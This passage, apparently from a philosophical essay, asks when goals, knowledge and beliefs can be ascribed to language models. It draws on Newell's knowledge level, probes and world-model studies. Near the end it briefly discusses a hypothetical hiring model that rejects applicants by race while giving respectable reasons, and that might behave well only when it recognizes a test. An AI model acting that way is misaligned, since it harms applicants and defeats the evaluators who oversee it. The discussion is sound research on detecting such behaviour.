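Newell's method requires a goal, and many people deny that a language model can have one. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, the economists Cook, Modig and two colleagues write that language models "don't actually want anything" because they aren't sentient, although training gives them tendencies similar to preferences. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meanings only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

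Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. The system doesn't have to be conscious or intelligent, and very simple creatures can qualify. Lederman and Mahowald also discuss how a model's text can refer to something new. This is hard to explain if the model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, but easy to explain if the model has intentions of its own. Goldstein and Lederman have applied interpretationism to ChatGPT, and Wilder recommends their work in *do llms have beliefs*.

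For Clara, the dispute is whether "she wants the guest to book" adds anything to "she produces the messages that somebody who wanted the guest to book would produce". Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument requires that it does. Newell's observer doesn't need it to, because both statements lead him to predict the $75 offer when the guest hesitates. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, he should stop saying that Clara *means* anything by her offer, but he can still predict it.

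Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set a higher standard than the interpretationists by considering a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key requirements of several philosophical theories of representation. Newell's definition of knowledge does not require internal representations, so a system could fail their test and still have knowledge in his sense.

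### What its goal is

After deciding what to treat as the agent, an observer still has to explain what it is doing when it produces text. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, approaches this through people's reasons for talking. Someone who asks a question, for example, wants to know something and believes the hearer may know it. The observer needs to find a desire and a belief that would explain a chatbot's replies in the same way.

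Ku and colleagues suggest starting from the training objective, because it is one of the few things people understand well about a language model. Developers first train these models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. McCoy and colleagues used this objective in *Embers of Autoregression* to forecast errors. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct output is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

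When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. The number 30 is more common in ordinary writing. GPT-4 also decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. An observer who ascribed to GPT-4 the goal of answering correctly and the knowledge of how to count would have predicted equal accuracy for 29 and 30.

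McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | text) ∝ P(answer) × P(text | answer)

The first factor is how common the answer is, and the second is how strongly the list supports it. As a simplification, suppose 29 and 30 are the only candidates, and the model chooses between them in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose also that 30 is 12.6 times as common as 29, and that the model's processing of the list favors the true number by 2.57 to 1. If the list has 30 letters, the odds in favor of "30" are 12.6 × 2.57, or about 32 to 1, and the model is right 97% of the time. If the list has 29 letters, the odds in favor of "29" are 2.57 / 12.6, or about 0.2 to 1, and the model is right 17% of the time. These percentages match GPT-4's scores only because 12.6 and 2.57 were chosen to produce them, so the match illustrates the explanation but isn't evidence for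 it.

The formula also shows that the errors come from a preference for common answers combined with unreliable counting. If the model counted perfectly, the list would rule out every wrong number, however common 30 is. A system can prefer common answers and count unreliably without having the goal of predicting text. Someone who glances into a room and has to say how many people are there will say 30 more readily than 29, even though she wants to be right. As with the two shops, an observer can therefore explain GPT-4's scores by saying that it wanted to produce probable text, or that it wanted the right number, counted badly and fell back on a common answer. McCoy and colleagues showed that the training objective is a good guide to a model's errors, but not that the model has that objective as its goal.

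McCoy's group repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer or the task was a common one, and it needed less reasoning in those cases. The formula gives a similar pattern if reasoning strengthens the evidence. With evidence of 100 to 1 instead of 2.57 to 1, the simplified model is right about 89% of the time when the answer is 29 and almost always when it is 30. GPT-4 and o1 are both old models now, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

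Ku and colleagues describe another task, choosing between gambles, in which reasoning also made models look more like Newell's agents. Models that reasoned step by step almost always took the gamble with the highest expected value. Without reasoning, models made noisy choices and sometimes ignored the probabilities. When researchers asked models to predict people's choices, the predictions were much more rational than the choices people actually make.

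The observer might also look for a goal in a model's later training, which rewards qualities such as helpfulness, caution and politeness. Cook and colleagues tried to infer goals from choices. In one of their games, the model divides a sum of money between itself and somebody else, and most models favored an equal split. The economists fitted these choices with a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player loses some satisfaction for every dollar of inequality. If a player keeps *x* dollars out of 10, and *x* is at least 5, her satisfaction is

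*x* − β(2*x* − 10)

where β is how much she minds being ahead. Keeping all 10 gives her 10 − 10β, and an equal split gives her 5. She therefore splits equally if β is more than 0.5 and keeps everything if it is less. The fitted aversion to inequality was stronger than experiments usually find in people.

An observer could ascribe to the models a strong wish for fairness, but this wish depends on how the prompt is worded. According to *What Do LLMs Want?*, models shifted toward keeping more money when the prompt hid the social side of the game or when the researchers adjusted the network's internal activations. Telling a model to play a persona had less effect. Wilder mentions a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that someone whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. This gives the observer a precise meaning for her beliefs.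 The theorem doesn't cover a system whose preferences depend on how the experimenter describes the game.

Perhaps the model's goal is to respond as the situation calls for, rather than to be fair. It would then share with a stranger and maximize the number in what looks like an arithmetic exercise. This goal has the advantage of explaining both results, but the observer would have to say in advance what the model would do in a new game if it had this goal.

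### Whether an observer can predict what a network will learn

So far the network has been fixed. Dietterich shows why knowing what is in the training data does not let an observer work out what a learner will know after training, even when the learner is very small.

ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan, learns to classify objects by building a decision tree, a sequence of tests such as "Is it red?" that ends in a classification. In Dietterich's example, the objects are pretty or ugly. Each is red or black, small or large, and a circle or a square, so there are eight possible objects. After one training example, a small red square labeled pretty, ID3 classifies every object as pretty, including a large black circle. After a second, a large black square labeled ugly, it classifies red objects as pretty and black objects as ugly, so it now classifies the large black circle as ugly.

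Size would have separated the two examples just as well as color. The two rules disagree about most of what ID3 hasn't seen:

| | If color decides | If size decides |
|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | pretty | pretty |
| Large red square | pretty | ugly |
| Large red circle | pretty | ugly |
| Small black square | ugly | pretty |
| Small black circle | ugly | pretty |
| Large black circle | ugly | ugly |

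Suppose the observer knows both examples and assumes that ID3's goal is to classify correctly. Of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight objects, 64 agree with the examples. For every unseen object, half of these 64 label it pretty and half label it ugly, so the observer cannot use the principle of rationality to predict how ID3 will classify any of them.

The observer can do better if he knows that ID3 is biased toward the smallest tree that fits the data. After one example, the smallest tree has no tests and always outputs "pretty". After two, it has a single test, which must be on color or size because both examples were squares. Knowing this bias, the observer can predict the first and last rows of the table, where the two rules agree, but not the four rows in between. Dietterich calls the choice of color over size arbitrary. To predict it, the observer would have to know something like the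 order in which the program checks the features. The order of checking also decided between the bus and the tram for the two travel programs.

Dietterich tries to describe the preference for small trees as knowledge that ID3 had from the start, but this does not work. If ID3 initially knows that either all objects are pretty or all are ugly, then one pretty object proves that all are pretty, as ID3 concludes. But the second example contradicts this knowledge, and no similar initial knowledge predicts what ID3 does next. Whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more are added, so a purely logical agent could never withdraw its conclusion about the large black circle.

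An agent that reasons with probabilities can change its mind as ID3 did. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.4 that everything is pretty, 0.4 that everything is ugly, 0.06 for each of the two rules about color and 0.04 for each of the two about size. After the first example, the probability that everything is pretty is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. After the second, only two rules remain, color with a probability of 0.6 and size with 0.4, so the agent leans toward color.

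Dietterich considered probability theory the best available tool for extending the knowledge level in this direction, though he thought it still needed a counterpart to the theory that gives logical sentences their meaning. This approach depends entirely on the starting probabilities, however, which the observer can't get from the training examples and has to infer from the learner. Ku and colleagues report that researchers have done this with GPT-4 by asking it to predict how long things last and working back to the assumptions that would produce its answers.

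Dietterich uses these examples to divide learning systems into three classes:

| Class | Does it gain knowledge? | Can the principle of rationality predict it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level learning | no | yes | the stacking program, which only gets faster |
| Determined knowledge-level learning | yes | yes | the database that hears that Homer is a man |
| Non-determined knowledge-level learning | yes | no | ID3 |

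A system's method doesn't always reveal its class. LEAP, a program for designing computer chips, derived general rules from example design steps by proving that the steps were legal, much as the stacking program did. But it then favored steps that followed those rules over other legal steps, assuming that the examples were good as well as legal. Its knowledge didn't imply this, so Dietterich puts LEAP in the same class as ID3.

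Training a language model on text belongs in the same class as ID3, because an observer who had only the training sentences would not have predicted the reversal curse. Models easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, which is more like the case of the database and Homer. A network's behavior can therefore be predictable from its prompt but not from its training data, so a list of that data is a poor basis for ascribing knowledge to the network.

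This also affects what developers can call a mistake. Dietterich says that the knowledge level provides a standard of correct behavior for the stacking program but not for ID3. Someone who wanted ID3 to classify by size can object to the result, but ID3 made no error in processing the examples.

Dietterich mentions another way to judge such learners, which is to ask in what environments their method would be sensible. In one version, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, a learner must be likely to arrive at approximately correct knowledge, given assumptions about its environment. GPT-4's preference for 30 looks better by this kind of standard, because 30 is the better guess in ordinary text. The preference causes trouble when somebody takes the model out of that environment and asks it to count.

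### What it takes to say that a model knows

Newell's standard for knowledge requires neither truth nor justification. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for language models, and used them to check whether a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, knows that platypuses are mammals.

The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, the last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The definitions then lead to different verdicts:

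| To know something, a model must | Does it know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|
| believe it, correctly, along with everything that follows and nothing that conflicts | no |
| believe it, correctly, and have a justification | yes, because it gave a sound explanation step by step |
| have it in a store of known facts | yes, if anything it states counts |
| believe it, correctly, only because it aims at the truth | unclear, because nobody can yet test this well |
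| believe it, correctly, in a way that mostly leads to correct, relevant predictions | yes, because most mammals don't lay eggs |

The "no" in the first row may be too harsh. A biology teacher who knows that the platypus lays eggs could still say that mammals don't, just as people say that birds fly. The answers conflict only if the one about mammals in general covers every mammal, and a follow-up question about exceptions might have settled whether it does.

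The last of these definitions is the closest to Newell's because it ties knowledge to what the knower can do with it. Unlike Newell's, it requires knowledge to be true, so it wouldn't count a belief that platypuses are birds. Newell's observer can handle the model's conflicting answers as long as he records which question produces which answer, as he did for the man with the glasses.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, on whether language models know things. Among the philosophers, 54% said that models don't know things now and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. In both groups, more people thought that models could know things in theory than thought they do now. 60% of the philosophers disagreed with the definition nearest to Newell's. Fierro and colleagues suspect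 that their wording of it, which included the word "useful", put some people off.

Yildirim and Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge. They grant language models *instrumental* knowledge, the ability to respond successfully to a wide range of tasks. People also have *worldly* knowledge, which relies on a world model, an internal structure that mirrors the objects and causes in the world. Machine translation shows how instrumental knowledge might exist without worldly knowledge, since a system can translate well from patterns in two languages while representing very little about what the sentences describe.

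Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in ten out of ten tries. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, it said the cube on the sphere was easier in eight out of ten tries. Someone who imagines the objects gives the same answer to both questions, but a system that compares how often phrases occur together may not. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 was doing something like this comparison.

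Instrumental knowledge resembles Newell's concept of knowledge, since both depend on what a system can do, though Yildirim and Paul reserve it for true statements. Ascribing worldly knowledge, by contrast, is a claim about a system's internal structures, which Newell left to the symbol level. From the first question alone, Newell's observer would have concluded that GPT-4 knew that balls balance better on boxes. The second question would have shown that he had ascribed too much, and he could have corrected this by limiting the ascription to the familiar words. Someone who demanded worldly knowledge would have withheld the ascription until he had some evidence of a world model.

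Yildirim and Paul expect a language model to acquire only as much of a world model as its training tasks make worthwhile. Predicting whether spilled water will run left or right requires a rough model of the table, while predicting its exact path requires a detailed one. If they are right, the language model should do well on the first question and worse on the second, and an observer can check that without looking inside the network.

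## Testing an ascription in new situations and against the network's internals

Asking a language model which way spilled water will run is a fair test of what an observer has ascribed to it, because he didn't use the answer in choosing the ascription. But holding back part of a record for testing isn't always enough. An observer might watch the adding machine that looks up its answers in a table and conclude from 4,000 sums that it knows how to add. If he then tests it on the other 4,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, it will get them all right. But these are the same kind of sum as the first 4,000, and the machine has no answer for 100 + 5. A test can decide between two ascriptions only in a situation where they predict different behavior.

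### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. He could predict where a planet would be, but not explain why. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's ellipses from a law that also applies to many other problems. The force between two bodies grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them:

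F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that can predict planetary orbits, as Kepler did, has also learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of the positions of a sun and up to ten planets. When it predicted orbits one step ahead in systems it had never seen, its average squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

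Next they trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got five different formulas from five samples of systems, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the mass of one body and not on the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was possible with the right information.

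The researchers supplied the true force at two moments in each test system, to allow for the objection that nobody could work out the force on a planet from its path alone, because its mass barely affects that path. Someone who knows the law needs only one of these values, because the force is a quarter as strong at twice the distance.

Before anyone asked the network about forces, an observer had only its orbit predictions to go on. By Newell's definition, he had no reason to ascribe to it the law of gravity rather than Kepler's weaker rules, because either one, combined with the goal of predicting the next position, correctly predicts the network's output. The researchers had generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation and had ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every path in the training data was an ellipse.

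The two ascriptions lead to different predictions when the goal changes. Newell's agent can use anything it knows for any goal, so an observer who ascribes knowledge of the law of gravity must expect the network to get forces right as well as orbits. Since the network got the forces wrong, Newell should say, on this evidence, that it knows where planets will be but doesn't know the law.

Newell could still reply that the orbit network has the law but failed to access it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without mentioning that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law when asked, so it would be odd to conclude that they don't know it. It is better to ascribe the law to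 them under an elicitation condition, namely that the question is recognizably about gravity. But nobody has found a circumstance in which the orbit network applies the law, so Newell's reply has no support.

(The extra training also changed the network's weights, so the network that predicted forces was not quite the one that predicted orbits. Vafa and colleagues were deliberately testing a learner, to see what it makes of a little new data. Newell's observer would have to count the training procedure as part of the agent.)

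### The same state, the same answer

Vafa and colleagues also built a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize in one way rather than another, such as ID3's preference for small decision trees.

Their simplest example is a counter that moves along a line of five squares, starting at square 1. The network learns to continue sequences of moves. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both leave the counter on square 2. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on 100 labeled sequences, and check whether it gives the same label to other sequences that end on the same square. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A network that keeps track of the square should pass. They also check that it can tell different squares apart, since a network that gave every sequence the same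 label would pass the first check.

The network trained on these moves always continued a sequence with a legal move. On the check of whether it treated the same square alike, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.27 for an otherwise identical network without the earlier training.

In Othello, the same type of network made legal moves more than 99% of the time, but scored only 0.70 on this check with the earlier training and 0.71 without it. When the researchers trained Othello networks to write out the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They also treated two different boards more alike when both boards allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover just enough of the board to tell which moves are legal, as Yildirim and Paul would expect.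 An observer can therefore say more accurately that the networks know which moves are legal but know only roughly where the discs are.

Like every test of an ascription, this one can only check whether a network has learned something that somebody has already thought of, such as the squares, the board or the law of gravity.

### What competence at many goals implies

The orbit network was good at one task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what must be true of an agent that is good at a great many. They prove their result under these assumptions:

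- The agent's surroundings have a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability of each result of an action never changes.
- The agent has at least two actions, sees the current state completely, and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.
- Somebody can set it goals of up to *n* steps, to be achieved in order, including goals of the form "either this sequence or that one".
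- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

Then anyone who knows which action the agent would take for each goal can calculate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state has a given result. The error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The traveler's bus is on time nine times in ten. If an agent with δ = 0.1 can handle goals of up to 11 steps, we can estimate that probability from its choices to within 0.14. The error is at most 0.045 with 101 steps and 0.014 with 1,001 steps. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the error with 101 steps may be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so an agent can be this competent without having learned that the event ever happens.

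The method makes the agent choose between goals that can't both succeed. Suppose the traveler is going to take the bus 100 times and must first pick a red or a blue ticket. Red wins if the bus is on time at least *k* times, and blue wins otherwise. If the bus is on time nine times in ten, red has a 58% chance of winning when *k* is 90 and a 45% chance when *k* is 91. So if she picks red for every *k* up to 90 and blue from 91 on, the observer can conclude, without riding the bus or asking her about it, that it is on time about nine times in ten.

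He can do this because he sets her goal and knows that she is good at achieving it. With the two shops, he couldn't separate what the woman knew from what she wanted. Richens and colleagues describe three directions of inference. Planning uses a goal and a model of the world to find actions, and goal inference uses actions and a model of the world to find the goal. Their method uses actions and goals to find the model of the world.

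The result fails for an agent that only has to achieve something with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no useful limits on any single probability, even if it always chooses perfectly. If the traveler picks the tram over the bus for one trip, the tram may be more reliable, but both could be nearly certain to arrive or nearly certain not to.

The theorem requires the agent to do fairly well at *every* goal, and real systems will rarely meet this requirement. The researchers also tested the method on agents they had trained in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, but they come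 from a very small world.

This result lets an observer who sees only behavior infer, from a system's success at many long and varied tasks, that it has learned what its actions lead to, whatever it is made of and however it stores the information. A record of the system's past behavior isn't enough to extract that information. The observer has to be able to set the system goals and see how it responds, and he needs some idea of how well the best possible agent would do. The proof also covers only agents that see the whole state of their surroundings, which rules out nearly everything that acts in the real world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove that restriction.

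Richens and colleagues claim to show only that the agent's choices encode a model of the world, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. Newell could claim more, because he defined knowledge by what an agent's choices require, and a model that follows from those choices is close to what he meant. The main difference is that knowledge in Newell's sense may be false, while their method recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the actual world. They also cover false models. If the observer instead assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own model, the same method recovers that model, right or wrong. This assumption is a graded version of the principle of rationality.

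The orbit network is consistent with all of this, partly because the two papers use "world model" differently. Richens and colleagues mean anything that predicts the next state accurately, and a network that predicts the next position of every planet comes close to having one. Vafa and colleagues mean the underlying quantities, such as masses and velocities, and they look for evidence that the network relies on them in a new task.

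### When the environment changes

Richens's agent faces new goals in familiar surroundings, whereas Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, kept the goal fixed and changed the surroundings. They make strong assumptions in the observer's favor. The agent has a causal model, which specifies how each thing it deals with depends on the others and on hidden factors, and it always takes the action that this model rates highest. The observer can see what the agent is trying to maximize. Wherever the observer has watched the agent, its model gives the correct probability for every result of every action, a condition they call grounding.

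In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Five groups of patients are equally common, but nobody can see which group a patient belongs to. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works, and it chooses B, which works for 60% of patients. Then doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the level that groups 1 and 4 have naturally. Two models fit everything the observer has seen:

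| Patients | What works without the second drug | What works with it, in one model | What works with it, in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | B | B | B |
| Group 2 | B | neither | A |
| Group 3 | A | B | A |
| Group 4 | both | both | both |
| Group 5 | neither | B | A |
| Success of A and B | 40% and 60% | 20% and 80% | 80% and 40% |

If the system has one model, it will keep choosing B, and if it has the other, it will switch to A. The observer could watch it treat a million patients without the second drug and still not know which model it has.

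He can sometimes do better than this, and it is easy to see when. The drug changes nothing for patients who already have that blood pressure, so what he has seen of them still holds. They make up 40% of all patients. B works for all of them, and A works for half, which is 20% of all patients. About the other 60% he knows nothing, and at worst B would fail for all of them and A would work for all of them. So B's lead over A is at least

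0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

Since this is below zero, he can't rule out that the system will prefer A. Now suppose that 90% of patients already have that blood pressure, and that those among them for whom B works make up 70% of all patients, while those for whom A works make up 30%. B's lead is then at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3, so he can be sure that the system will choose B. Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove that this reasoning can't be improved on without further assumptions, because whenever the lower bound on B's lead isn't positive, two models fit all the observed behavior but lead to different choices.

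If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, no record of its past behavior lets the observer rule out any choice. Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions, and the limits get wider. If the system maximizes something other than what the observer sees, and he knows nothing about how the two are related, he can again infer nothing about its choices after the change. Here the old problem of inferring goals from behavior also affects predictions, because the situation is new.

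An observer cannot infer some of an agent's views from its behavior, even when the situation stays the same. One example is whether the system thinks a particular patient would have done equally well had she belonged to another ethnic group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behavior is compatible with the system expecting no difference and with it expecting a large one.

Seeing the system in varied situations helps the observer. If he could watch it treat even one patient who takes the second drug, he could tell from its choice which of the two models in the table it has. More generally, Bellot and colleagues prove that seeing an agent in several environments can only narrow the limits. The OPEN sign outside the shop helped for the same reason. Even complete competence at goals in one environment is no substitute for this variety. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve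 any goal in familiar surroundings without knowing which of two things that occur together causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody changes one of them.

### Right answers that a model never gives

An observer who can read a network's activations may be able to choose between two models of the network that both fit its behavior. The observer may also find that the network has information it doesn't express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured such unexpressed factual information in *Inside-Out*.

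The researchers measure how well a model knows the answer to a question by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and finding the fraction of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. This fraction depends on how they rank the answers. The *external* measures use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. They are the probability that the model would give the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* measure uses a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's activations as it processes the question and answer. The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions.

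One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. There were six candidate answers, two right and four wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma, a Google model, was to give them put the right answer ahead in only three pairs, because Gemma was most likely to say BMW. Ranking by the probability of "True" put the right answer ahead in five pairs, and ranking by the probe did so in all eight.

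Across about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, the internal score was higher than the best external one for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, a model from Meta. When all 1,000 of a model's answers to a question were wrong, the researchers added the right answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

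Someone who had asked one of these questions a thousand times would have said that the model didn't know the answer. That ascription is poor partly because he asked in only one way. He could also have observed the model's behavior by showing it an answer and asking whether it was correct, and in every comparison this measure beat the other two external ones. The difference is the one between checking "dreamt" and coming up with it. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as knowledge that an internal measure shows and *no* external measure matches, but they could try only three external measures, with one wording of each question. An observer could also ask the model to choose between two companies, or let it reason before it answers, which helped in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

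The rest of the gap may not be the model's knowledge. On Newell's account, a structure provides knowledge only together with a process that reads it, and here that process is the probe, which the researchers supplied. The network and the probe together form a system that knows who makes the Volvo B58. Whether the network alone knows this, in Newell's sense, depends on whether any part of it ever reads that information when selecting an answer.

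So hidden knowledge doesn't refute defining knowledge by behavior, but it does show how easily an observer can stop testing too early. A thousand answers can look like a lot of evidence even when, as here, they all came from the same circumstance.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe can find a pattern in a network's activations that correlates with the truth but has no effect on what the network does, so such a correlation is not enough to make an internal state a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for belief, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

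**Accuracy.** The beliefs the probe finds should mostly be true on settled questions the model should be able to answer. This isn't enough, because on any such set of questions other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe with more than 80% accuracy on statements of common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probe had some training on other negated sentences.

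The state should be coherent, giving opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, the same verdict on two wordings of one claim, and sensible verdicts on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". An observer can check this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't believe both that it is and that it isn't. Coherence isn't enough either, since a state that tracks what most Westerners believe can also be fairly coherent.

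**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading the state work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise the observer can't use it for questions whose answers he doesn't know, which are the ones he cares about. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity in current models. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern that marks true statements can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

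For an internal state to count as a belief, the model should use it to choose its outputs. Researchers can test this by altering the state. For example, they could find the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift them toward false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the belief.

By these standards, the probe in *Inside-Out* has passed only part of the test. It is accurate on questions it wasn't trained on. But the researchers used one wording per question and no negations, so they didn't test coherence, and they read the activations without altering them, so they have no evidence that the network uses what the probe detects. There is such evidence for the board in the Othello network, since the network's moves changed when researchers altered it. But Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that such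 a network may rely on the board to choose legal moves and largely ignore it when learning something else, so evidence that a network uses a state for one purpose doesn't establish that it will use it for another.

### Whether an ascription needs internal evidence

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations, and that people understood one another's beliefs for thousands of years without seeing inside anyone's head. They look inside language models for practical reasons. Decision theorists find out what a person believes by offering a choice of bets, such as a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about it. They also argue that a model's behavior is limited to producing text, while researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it.

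Their point about behavior was stronger when language models only produced text. An assistant like Clara can also make bookings, so an observer has more evidence. Richens and colleagues' method also avoids the problem of payment. The traveler's choice between tickets is a kind of bet, but the observer doesn't need to know what she wants to win, because he sets the goal. This works for a model to the extent that it pursues the goals people give it.

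There is still a good case for leaving representation out of the definition of knowledge. The three adding machines knew the same sums, though nothing inside them was alike. Uniformity is the condition that fits worst with this, because it would count against a network that stores facts about cities and facts about numbers differently, even if the network answered every question correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a scattered representation would be useless to the person measuring it. That is a reason to hope for uniformity, but it doesn't show that a system without it knows less.

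Researchers also need behavior to interpret internal evidence. Their only evidence that a pattern of activations represents truth is that it occurs with true statements, and their only evidence that the model uses the pattern is that altering it changes the model's answers. Richens and colleagues add that when researchers use a probe, it can be unclear whether the information is in the network or in the probe. Their own method needs only the agent's choices, so it works even when the weights are secret.

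Bellot and colleagues have shown, however, that behavior in one environment can remain consistent with two models no matter how long the observer watches. If he can't test the system in the new situation first, because it is dangerous or hasn't happened yet, the network's internals may be the only other evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a model that interviews job applicants, rejects some of them because of their race, and gives a respectable reason each time. An observer could expose it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in race. But he has to suspect race before he can design the test, and a system that recognized the test might behave well during it. Finding the real reason in the activations would avoid both problems, if we knew how to do it. Newell would not object in principle, since he too had the observer turn to the level below when a prediction failed.

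The two sides are partly answering different questions. Newell's definition is about what it means for a system to know something, while Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are about how to find out when the recorded behavior isn't enough. An observer can accept both if he treats an internal reading as a prediction about behavior he hasn't seen. For the Volvo B58, the probe ranks Volvo Buses above BMW, so he should expect to find some ordinary circumstance in which Gemma does too. He might ask it to choose between the two companies, or to name the maker after describing the vehicle. If such predictions succeed for many questions, he has good evidence that the model knows the answers and that the usual way of asking fails to bring them out. If the model never acts on the ranking in the many circumstances he tries, the probe has found a pattern in the activations that Newell's observer has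 no reason to call knowledge.
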